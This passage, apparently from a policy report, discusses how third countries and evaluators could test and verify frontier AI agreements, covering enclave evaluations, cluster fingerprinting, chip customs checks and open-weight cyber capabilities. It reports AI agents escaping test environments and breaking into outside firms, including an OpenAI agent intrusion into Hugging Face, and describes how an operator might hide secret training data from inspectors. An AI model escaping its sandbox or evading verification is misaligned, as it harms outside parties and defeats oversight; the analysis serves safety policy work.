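Private companies and non-profits do much of the practical testing. They can often hire specialists faster than a government, and a country may be able to use them before it has built an institute. Australia took part in both 2025 exercises before it had its AI Safety Institute. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, credits researchers from five organisations: Data61 (part of the national science agency), a university institute, the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs.

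A private evaluator may have a conflict of interest if the developer pays for the test or can withhold future work. A public institute usually has its own budget but may also depend on the developer for access to its models. Governments could reduce the conflict by paying private evaluators themselves and requiring them to publish their methods.

A tester's competence matters as much as its independence. In 2026, models from Meta and Google reached outside companies during tests run with Irregular, a security contractor. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, though it had an interest in faulting its contractor. Even if Meta was right, a developer that hands over a capable model shares responsibility for checking the test environment.

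These incidents show that adding an evaluator can do more harm than good. A poorly written test wastes time and may give false reassurance, but a poorly isolated one can harm people who never agreed to take part. How well isolation protects outsiders depends largely on the least careful evaluator, since careful work by nine evaluators doesn't protect an outside company from the tenth. Before receiving a capable model, an evaluator should be able to show that someone outside its team has checked its isolation. It should also have staff who watch the test and can stop it, and a plan for warning anyone affected.

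Those requirements could shut out small institutes if everyone had to meet them for every test. Simulated tools like those in the July 2025 exercise are a sensible starting point. They make the test less realistic, and some agents notice that the tools are simulated, but a mistake is much less likely to reach the outside world. An institute could start with simulations and weaker models, then take on riskier tests once it has a good record.

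### Duplication or useful repetition

The main objection to more institutes is that they would repeat each other's work. Skilled testers are scarce, and each new evaluator takes up some of a developer's time and adds another way for secrets to leak.

The statistics partly support this objection. If the 156 tasks in the July exercise were a random sample of possible tasks, a pass rate of 46 percent would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Rerunning the same tasks would show how much the agent's behaviour varies between attempts, but not whether the tasks were typical. If five institutes each wrote 156 different tasks of similar quality, the margin would fall to about 3.5 points. Adding new tasks is therefore usually more useful than rerunning the old ones.

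Repeating tests is better for catching mistakes. Suppose each institute has a 10 percent chance of making a serious error in setting up a test. If only one institute runs the test, nobody may notice the error. If a second institute repeats it and its errors are unrelated to the first's, both will be wrong only 1 percent of the time. In another 18 percent of cases exactly one will be wrong, and the conflicting results should prompt someone to look for the error.

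This works less well if both institutes use the same software. If half of the 10 percent risk came from a fault in a shared program, both would be wrong about 5 percent of the time, and their agreement would make the false result look more reliable. Widespread use of Inspect makes results easier to compare but also creates this danger. A second institute's test is most useful when it changes something that could be hiding an error, as Japan and Australia did in February 2025 when they ran the models in slightly different computing environments.

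The best use of a second institute therefore depends on the consequences of the result. For routine tests, institutes should divide up the languages and dangers and repeat only a small sample of each other's work. Full repetition is justified when a result could stop a release or support an accusation that a state has broken an agreement. In a dispute between the United States and China, for instance, neither government is likely to accept a test that only the other's institute has run. A third country could provide a result that both might believe, but only if it can run the whole test itself.

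## Logistics: sites, meetings and verification staff

A third country's test can settle a dispute between the United States and China only if both admit its testers and accept the testing site. Logistics here means whatever rivals need to meet, inspect and communicate, including meeting places, secretariats, inspectors, secure testing sites, communication channels and customs checks on chips.

People often describe the third country's advantage in this work as neutrality, meaning that it has no stake in which rival comes out ahead and can resist pressure from both. Neutrality is different from competence, and the two matter to different degrees.

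| Service | What a third country offers that a leading state can't | Need for neutrality | Need for competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting place | A venue that neither rival controls | High | Low |
| Secretariat | Drafts and records that neither rival's officials wrote | High | Moderate |
| Inspectors | A finding that comes from neither rival | High | High |
| Secure testing site | Premises outside both rivals' police powers | High | High |
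| Communication channel | A relay when direct contact has broken down | High | Low |
| Customs checks | Legal power to open shipments at its own ports | Lower, if both rivals see the records | High |

Switzerland carried messages between Washington and Tehran for decades after 1980. That work required trust and discretion but no knowledge of the subject. An AI inspector needs the same trust and must also be able to tell whether a training record is false.

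### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on. Eight scientists, including three from American universities and two from Tsinghua University in Beijing, had prepared a draft. Participants commented on it over several rounds, and the organisers aimed to keep the points that most participants agreed on. The result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

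Participants came from American companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Researchers at Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also took part, but nobody from China's large technology companies did. Everyone took part as an individual, so an OpenAI researcher's signature did not commit OpenAI.

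Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. This time, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists contributors from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft took part again. British, Japanese, South Korean and EU officials also contributed, but neither year's list identifies anyone as a US federal official.

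Singapore supplied staff as well as a venue. Four of the seven people in the 2026 secretariat worked for its Infocomm Media Development Authority, two came from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, and one came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The steering committee had five members from Chinese institutions, four from American ones, three from Singapore and two from Canada. The American or Chinese government could have organised the same meeting, but researchers from the other country would have had more difficulty attending and could have dismissed the result more easily.

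The participants looked for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors lose little by sharing. The document compares this to Boeing and Airbus exchanging information on aviation safety. Its examples for AI include risk thresholds and some verification methods. The 2026 edition also calls for hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a commitment without exposing proprietary information.

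So far, people have mainly used the Consensus as a basis for more work of the same kind. The 2026 edition updates the research agenda and adds a companion report, based on developers' own practices, with ten principles for managing AI agents. Astralis Foundation cites the Consensus as an example of a middle power making AI development safer. It is harder to point to a grant, a law or a joint US–Chinese project that came out of it. Four large Chinese companies first took part in the second year, which suggests that repeated hosting builds trust, although growing commercial interest in agents could explain it just as well.

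### The summits and Geneva

Governments have also met at AI summits in Britain in 2023, South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in February 2026. At the Indian summit, the Swiss president announced that Geneva would host the 2027 summit, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

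The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre, back to back with a yearly conference of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* reports that the summit's priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of the technology. The Swiss minister in charge, Albert Rösti, called Geneva "the natural home for this work" because so many international organisations and diplomatic missions are there.

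Switzerland has appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. As a former director-general of CERN, she has experience running a scientific institution that many states control jointly. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) puts the summit's cost at about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may help pay, but the government says they must not gain undue influence. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that Rösti has acknowledged the budget is rather small.

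A summit gives governments a deadline, but it can't make them agree. The United States and China both signed the declaration at the 2023 summit, but the United States declined to sign the one in Paris two years later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one under which states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the limit on training compute. That would require a conference hall and a permanent staff to follow the technology between meetings.

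### What a third-country inspector would do

If the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model above a certain size without passing specified safety tests, an inspector would have to establish that each declared training run was what its operator claimed and that there were no undeclared runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how states might do this for work that uses thousands of advanced chips over several months. It sets out six partly independent layers of checks. Three use hardware, either in the chips or attached to them, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence services.

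The table shows what a third country could do at each step and how far developers and researchers had got by late 2026.

| Step | Third country's job | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Register the data centres | Keep identical records for both rivals | Proposed |
| Seal the records of what they do | Receive and store digital fingerprints | Prototype under construction |
| Rerun selected computations | Choose the sample and guard the machines | Prototype under construction, on one rack |
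| Report a pass or fail | Release only the agreed result | Tested for evaluating a small commercial model; proposed for treaties |
| Look for hidden sites | Interview staff, protect whistleblowers and trace chips | Proposed for AI |

The register would begin with the two governments telling each other where their large data centres are. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends this exchange as groundwork for verification and because it would help each side judge whether the other was close to building something dangerous. A third country could keep the register, but the two governments would have to supply the information.

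The inspector needs records that the operator can't alter later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every connection between a data centre and the outside world to calculate a fingerprint, or hash, of all the data passing through. The operator keeps the data, and the inspector gets only the fingerprints, from which nobody can reconstruct the data.

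The device must not help either side to cheat. An operator might hide the results of a secret training run in unused parts of ordinary network messages, so the device rewrites those parts and evens out the timing. The operator also needs to know that the inspector's line carries only fingerprints, so a passive splitter in the optical cable gives the operator an identical copy of the signal to check. Neither side then has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

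Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design for their device, and they expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo says it is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test cluster where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its findings, including failures. These are the companies' own accounts, but Lucid's arrangement should produce results that outsiders can judge.

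The inspector then picks sealed records at random for the kind of rerun described earlier, and the operator sends the data behind them to a separate cluster. Baker and colleagues say both parties would need to be able to physically secure this cluster. A third country could provide the building, guards and electricity, and let both rivals examine the machines before sealing the room.

Finally, the machines must report a result without revealing the operator's secrets. One way is to use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts data in memory so that even the owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports the first use of this technique to test a proprietary model of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's class on another organisation's private questions. Google loaded that model into an enclave on a single Nvidia H100. The American auditing institute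 AVERI tested it with prompts that had never been given to any model, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about harms specific to Singapore. The evaluators did not receive the model's parameters, and Google did not receive their prompts.

The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. The engineers couldn't remove all the proprietary code from the model's software, so the evaluators couldn't inspect everything that ran. Google's services also signed and checked the certificate showing which software was in the enclave. The guarantee holds only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against the user, and here both were American. AVERI accepted these terms, but the Chinese government probably would not. A third country could take over the cloud provider's role by running the machines, but it would still depend on the chip maker.

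The pilot was also far smaller than a treaty inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers this kind of chip protection suitable for checks on a single processor but not yet for whole training runs, which use hundreds or thousands of them. AVERI's staff read the model's replies to judge them, whereas a treaty inspector might be allowed to release only one word, so the parties would have to agree in advance on exactly what the machines calculate.

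None of these steps reveals an undeclared data centre. To find one, Baker and colleagues turn to intelligence services and to the people who would build and run it. Whistleblower schemes and interviews need no new technology, but they work poorly if only a few loyal employees know the secret. A third country could offer whistleblowers asylum, which neither the United States nor China could credibly promise its own citizens. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that provides for both whistleblower protection and asylum.

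### Customs checks on chips

A large hidden data centre needs many chips, and most chips cross a border before anyone installs them. Customs officers could record the serial numbers of AI chips on arrival and departure and compare the totals with what inspectors find. If a country imports 50,000 chips, re-exports 10,000 and documents that it scrapped 1,000, inspectors should find 39,000. If they find 37,000, someone has to account for the other 2,000.

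A gap of that size would not matter much for the largest training runs. The run of 10^26 operations discussed earlier takes about 70 million H100-hours, so 2,000 H100s would need four years to complete it. The estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China could do it in four and a half days if someone linked them all efficiently. Customs checks can therefore miss some small shipments and still be useful, as long as they detect sustained smuggling.

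*The Closing Window* recommends tracking AI hardware and investing in chip monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses how the H100's security features might help prove a chip's location, so that its owner could not simply report a false one. Both ideas are still only proposals for an international agreement.

Even a third country that isn't neutral can inspect chips passing through its ports, where American and Chinese officers have no right to open a crate. But if it checked shipments only for the United States, China would see this as help in enforcing American export controls. Sending both governments the same records would make the checks easier to accept as part of an agreement. It would also expose commercial information about buyers, so the customs service might have to replace their names with codes.

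### The nuclear-test monitoring network

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and its monitoring system is the largest existing example of many countries supplying sites for verification. The CTBTO, the Vienna-based organisation that runs the system, plans 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the stations had been certified by the end of 2025.

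The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Analysts can work out where a signal came from by comparing when it reaches several stations. A network with stations only in rich countries would have large gaps, so remote hosts such as Palau and the Cook Islands are valuable. The system detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests without needing North Korea's permission.

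Host states own and operate the stations but must follow the organisation's technical rules, as CTBTO's *Facility Agreements* explains. Member states' contributions fund the organisation, which under the treaty covers the running costs of most stations. Hosts pay to run the 120 auxiliary seismic stations. The members adopted a budget for 2026 and 2027 with no nominal growth, even though much of the equipment is ageing. The organisation's head described voluntary contributions as "increasingly critical".

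Even this network depends on customs clearance. In 2025 it sent equipment to 63 host countries, and a delay can leave a station without a part it needs. An AI inspectorate that moved sealed computers between countries would have the same problem, and someone might also tamper with a machine while it sat in a warehouse.

Monitoring stations send their data to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna, which shares the data and its analysis with member states. The states, rather than the organisation, decide whether an event was a nuclear test. This reduces the need for a neutral judge, because a government that distrusts the analysts can examine the same signals itself. An AI inspectorate could copy only part of this. It could give both rivals fingerprints of the data, but sharing the data itself would reveal the secrets the arrangement is meant to protect.

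Location also matters much less for AI. A seismic station in Namibia can detect an explosion in North Korea, but a sealed room in Namibia can't be used to monitor a data centre in Tennessee unless the data centre's operator sends information to it. Satellites can detect a large data centre from its buildings and power supply, but they can't show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. An inspector needs the operator's consent to find that out.

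The closer comparison is with the treaty's on-site inspections, in which a team would visit the site of a suspected test. These can't begin until the treaty enters into force, so none has taken place in thirty years, although the remote monitoring system is nearly complete. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* counts 178 ratifications, but nine of the 44 countries that must ratify the treaty still haven't, including the United States and China.

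*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control for years, and that the American drug industry lobbied against biological weapons inspections in the 1990s to protect its trade secrets. AI developers have similar secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that some data centres may also be on military bases, which would make access even harder.

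Third countries can help prepare for inspections before anyone agrees to them. The CTBTO held a training exercise in Hungary in 2024 and chose Namibia for a full field exercise in 2026, the first since 2014. A country with a modest public data centre could similarly let American and Chinese inspectors practise finding a staged violation together, without putting either side's secrets at risk. This would cost little, and the host would not have to be perfectly neutral.

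### Is any wealthy state neutral?

A country that can afford a secure cluster and skilled inspectors probably has close ties to the United States, China or both. South Korea and Japan are American allies. The Gulf states present themselves as open to both sides, but the largest AI campus in Abu Dhabi is a project with American companies. Nearly every candidate buys American chips and trades heavily with China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) accepts that staying unaligned has become harder, but argues that countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India can gain influence as certifiers because the two powers can't credibly check each other. This argument is untested, since no third country has yet certified an AI commitment between them.

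Strict neutrality may not be necessary if the procedure leaves little room for bias. If both rivals hold copies of the fingerprints a host stores, the host can't change them unnoticed. Inspectors could also work in pairs, one trusted by Washington and the other by Beijing, with a result counting only when both sign it. This would prevent a biased inspector from inventing a finding, but that inspector could still block one, and a country determined to cheat might welcome the deadlock. The parties would need to decide beforehand what happens when the inspectors disagree, such as an automatic second test.

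Procedure helps less when the evidence is ambiguous. If a rerun differs slightly from the original, someone has to decide whether the cause is ordinary rounding or a forged record. An inspector whose government fears losing its chip supply may favour the supplier without realising it.

The United States and China might also prefer to handle verification themselves. Under the agreement proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, each would run its own verification with support from an international agency. Under Cold War treaties, each side similarly relied on its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. The two governments have had plans for a direct channel on AI incidents since September 2026, so they don't need a host to talk. A third country would help most where one rival refuses to let the other's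 officials into a building but would accept officials from another country.

### How easily can a host be replaced?

Meeting places are plentiful, and the AI summits have had a different host each time. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a G7 meeting in France with AI executives, a UN dialogue in Geneva for all 193 member states and preparations for a large conference in China, all within roughly six weeks of summer 2026. If Switzerland withdrew, another country would probably offer a venue within weeks. Switzerland can therefore expect little in return for hosting, for the same reason that interchangeable verifiers earn little.

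A working inspection site would take much longer to replace. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle in their pilot had shifted from computing to the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. A country that already had such agreements with developers on both sides, and whose inspectors and computing cluster both sides had vetted, could shorten preparation for a new treaty by months or years. Singapore comes closest, since it has convened American and Chinese researchers and tested a closed American model under these conditions. It has not done the same with a closed Chinese model, which would be a useful next step for any country that hopes to inspect both.

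## Smaller developers: open models, incident disclosure and shared precautions

Companies below the frontier are unlikely to host inspections, but their models, users and computer systems can all be useful to a safety regime. These companies include the Chinese developers of several of the strongest open-weight models, if the frontier is set at California's threshold of 10^26 training operations. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each used between 4 and 6 × 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the threshold, to train models they released around the start of 2026. Their newer models may have taken more.

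### Models that outsiders can take apart

Some developers publish not only a model's finished parameters but also the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, does this for its OLMo models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, did the same in 2023 for Pythia, a set of 16 small models with 154 checkpoints each.

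| What the developer provides | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| Access through a website or paid service | Ask questions and judge the answers |
| Final parameters | Study the model's internal workings and retrain it |
| Parameters and checkpoints | Find out when in training a behaviour appeared |
| Parameters, checkpoints, data and code | Change the data, train again and measure the difference |

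If a model contains information that would help someone make a biological weapon, researchers with the model's parameters can test how well its safeguards hide it. To find out whether leaving certain documents out of the training data would have prevented the problem, they need to train two otherwise identical models, one with those documents and one without.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a project involving EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered data for one model. For the others, they first removed documents related to biological threats, using a list of suspicious terms and a small text classifier. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the total computing.

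The filtered models did little better than chance on a multiple-choice test of the dangerous knowledge, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this text as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt, so filtering gives little protection when a model can search for the missing documents.

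In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much about AI behaving badly. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, varying how many artificial documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI the training data included. Extra documents about good behaviour cut the rate of misaligned answers in their tests from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

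Such experiments are affordable. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so one of the *Deep Ignorance* models needed about 2.3 × 10^22 operations. On the assumptions used earlier for a frontier run, that is about 16,000 H100-hours, which would cost less than $50,000 at $3 an hour. The small scale is also a weakness, because a run at California's threshold would use about 4,400 times as many operations, and a much larger model might work out the missing biology from related science that the filter left in.

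Frontier developers can also do this kind of research, and in 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on filtering training data. But a fully open project lets anyone attack the filtered models and check the claim, which is hard with most commercial models because their developers keep the training code private.

### The Hugging Face disclosure

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and datasets, and builds small models of its own. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its internal network. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to help sort its security alerts, and noticed the intrusion by connecting several of these alerts. It then had its own AI agents analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

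The company reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and told law enforcement. It also closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, began replacing credentials and tightened its controls. Serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, so this change suggests staff learned of it later than they should have.

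Hugging Face didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and published a statement the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had been trying to do well in a test of hacking skills. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave in August. He writes that OpenAI investigated internally, then asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials involved and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

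Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

Hugging Face's work was therefore valuable even though OpenAI eventually found the cause itself. Hugging Face had begun cancelling credentials and had warned its users at least four days before OpenAI knew who the victim was. It also had its own record of what the agents did, so outsiders didn't have to rely only on OpenAI's account. But this is a single case, involving a company with unusually good AI engineers. A hospital or a small software firm might not have noticed the same intrusion.

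The investigation also showed that safeguards on closed models can obstruct defenders. Hugging Face tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It instead ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident, but says this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Providers could partly solve this problem by approving security teams in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

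On 3 September Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave the platform open. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and Anthropic and has invested in both. If another developer's agents break into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's managers may have to choose between warning the public quickly and protecting one of their owner's largest customers. Nothing suggests that Nvidia has interfered with a disclosure, and it could well pay for better security. It also has a commercial reason to keep the platform open, because people who download models need processors to run them.

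The sale still makes Hugging Face less convincing as an independent witness. Nvidia could limit the damage by letting the platform's security team publish incident reports without the parent company's approval, by a deadline announced in advance. An outside body could keep copies of the logs. These measures would help most if Nvidia adopted them before the next incident.

### How long a capability stays out of reach

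Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had published its parameters in June, and an attacker could have downloaded the same model. When a leading developer restricts a dangerous capability, the benefit lasts only until someone else publishes a model with the same capability. Several groups have tried to measure how long that takes.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The average gap in score was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. The uncertainty around each score is larger than the difference between these two, so the average is more informative than any single pair.

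The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The models also made repeated attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

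| Measurement | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, October 2025 | Best available | About 3 |
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | Best available | 4 |
| AISI's internal cyber tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI's short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI's short cyber tasks, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
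| AISI's simulated attack, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| AISI's simulated attack, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

AISI's headline figure of four to seven months slightly understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro trails the frontier. In the simulated attack, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them, and a model may stall because of poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

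It isn't clear that open models are catching up. AISI found a narrower cyber gap in 2026 than in 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate of the general capability gap rose from about three months to four. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its cyber index. The tests differ too much to form one trend, but all of them show a lag of months.

AISI describes this delay as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. A lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November. AISI warns against assuming that open models will match those jumps on the same schedule, and the open models available that summer had not matched them.

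Kimi K3 still trailed the strongest American models in tests of cyberattack capability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model completed 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of control over the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. The simulated network had no active defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

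Capabilities spread because researchers publish methods, engineers change employers, and the computing needed for a given level of performance gets cheaper. A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven. If distillation is important, a leader that keeps its model entirely private keeps its lead longer than one that sells access, because outsiders cannot collect the private model's answers.

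Models may also gain cyber skill as a by-product of getting better at programming. Z.ai's published description of its newer model, *GLM-5.3*, calls its cyber capability "emergent" and says it "developed faster than we expected". The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, so the improvement came entirely from later training. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically had the model practise finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai therefore chose to develop at least part of the capability, and a developer worried about misuse could have left that practice out.

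### What the smaller Seoul signatories published

If restraint by the leading developers gains only a few months, the precautions of the companies behind them matter a great deal. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the main shared promise, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework stating which severe risks it would treat as intolerable, how it would test for them and what it would do to reduce them. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model that it couldn't keep within those limits. Four more companies joined later.

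Twelve of the twenty developers had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most were large American companies, but four smaller developers had also published one.

| Company | Main content of its framework |
|---|---|
| Magic (United States) | Full tests for dangerous capabilities once a model scores above 50 percent on a public programming benchmark |
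| Naver (South Korea) | A review of its most capable models every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | Thresholds for biological and cyber threats, with stricter security and release rules at higher levels |
| Cohere (Canada) | Tests for misuse and harmful output in business settings, mainly by comparison with its earlier models |

Magic's approach suits a small company because it postpones expensive tests until a cheap one suggests they are needed. But Magic has to update the trigger as the field advances, and a programming score would miss a model that is weak at coding but knows a lot about pathogens. Cohere's method could miss gradual change. If each version is only slightly more dangerous than the last, none of them looks alarming, but the fifth may be much more dangerous than the first.

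There is little sign that these companies have kept their frameworks current. METR records a later update only for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published frameworks in March, and METR found the same twelve in December.

Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the companies behind the leading open-weight models, never signed the Seoul commitments. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* partly fill the gap. They include a promise to share frontier safety research with the public, and Alibaba, Zhipu and 01.AI were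 among the first to sign them.

Larger companies also broke their promises. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen original signatories had not met every part of the Seoul commitments, including Meta and xAI as well as Mistral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that outside reviewers later concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development at dangerous thresholds. A smaller company that copied the leading companies' 2024 rules might now have stricter rules than they do.

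In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which came last. Transparency contributed to Anthropic's lead, so a company that publishes little may score badly even if its private practice is better. However, outsiders can't give it credit for precautions they can't see. METR offers a sample framework for companies below the frontier, so a small developer would not have to start from scratch.

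A published framework is only a rough guide to a developer's precautions. METR had listed Z.ai among the companies without one, but in August 2026 Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks because of the model's cyber skills. During that time it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and strengthened the model's safeguards. It then released the parameters under a licence that lets almost anyone use and alter them.

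### The dispute over publishing capable models

Supporters of open models argue that defenders need them as much as attackers do. Z.ai's slogan was that an open world "must also have an open shield". The company claims its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. Axios reports that Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, believes a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. AISI also sees benefits in open models. An organisation can run one without sending its data to anyone, and the developer can't later change or withdraw it. AISI's researchers also need model parameters for some of their safety work.

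Critics object that publishing a model's parameters can't be undone. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users and improve its filters, but it loses these options once people have copies. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3. CAISI notes that people who run GLM-5.2 themselves can get round its safeguards. In the joint British and American tests, conducted before Moonshot published Kimi K3's parameters, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

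Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, considers Delangue's view overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also publicly warned about open-weight models with leading cyber capabilities soon after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. His argument warrants close scrutiny because OpenAI sells access to competing models, though that doesn't make it wrong.

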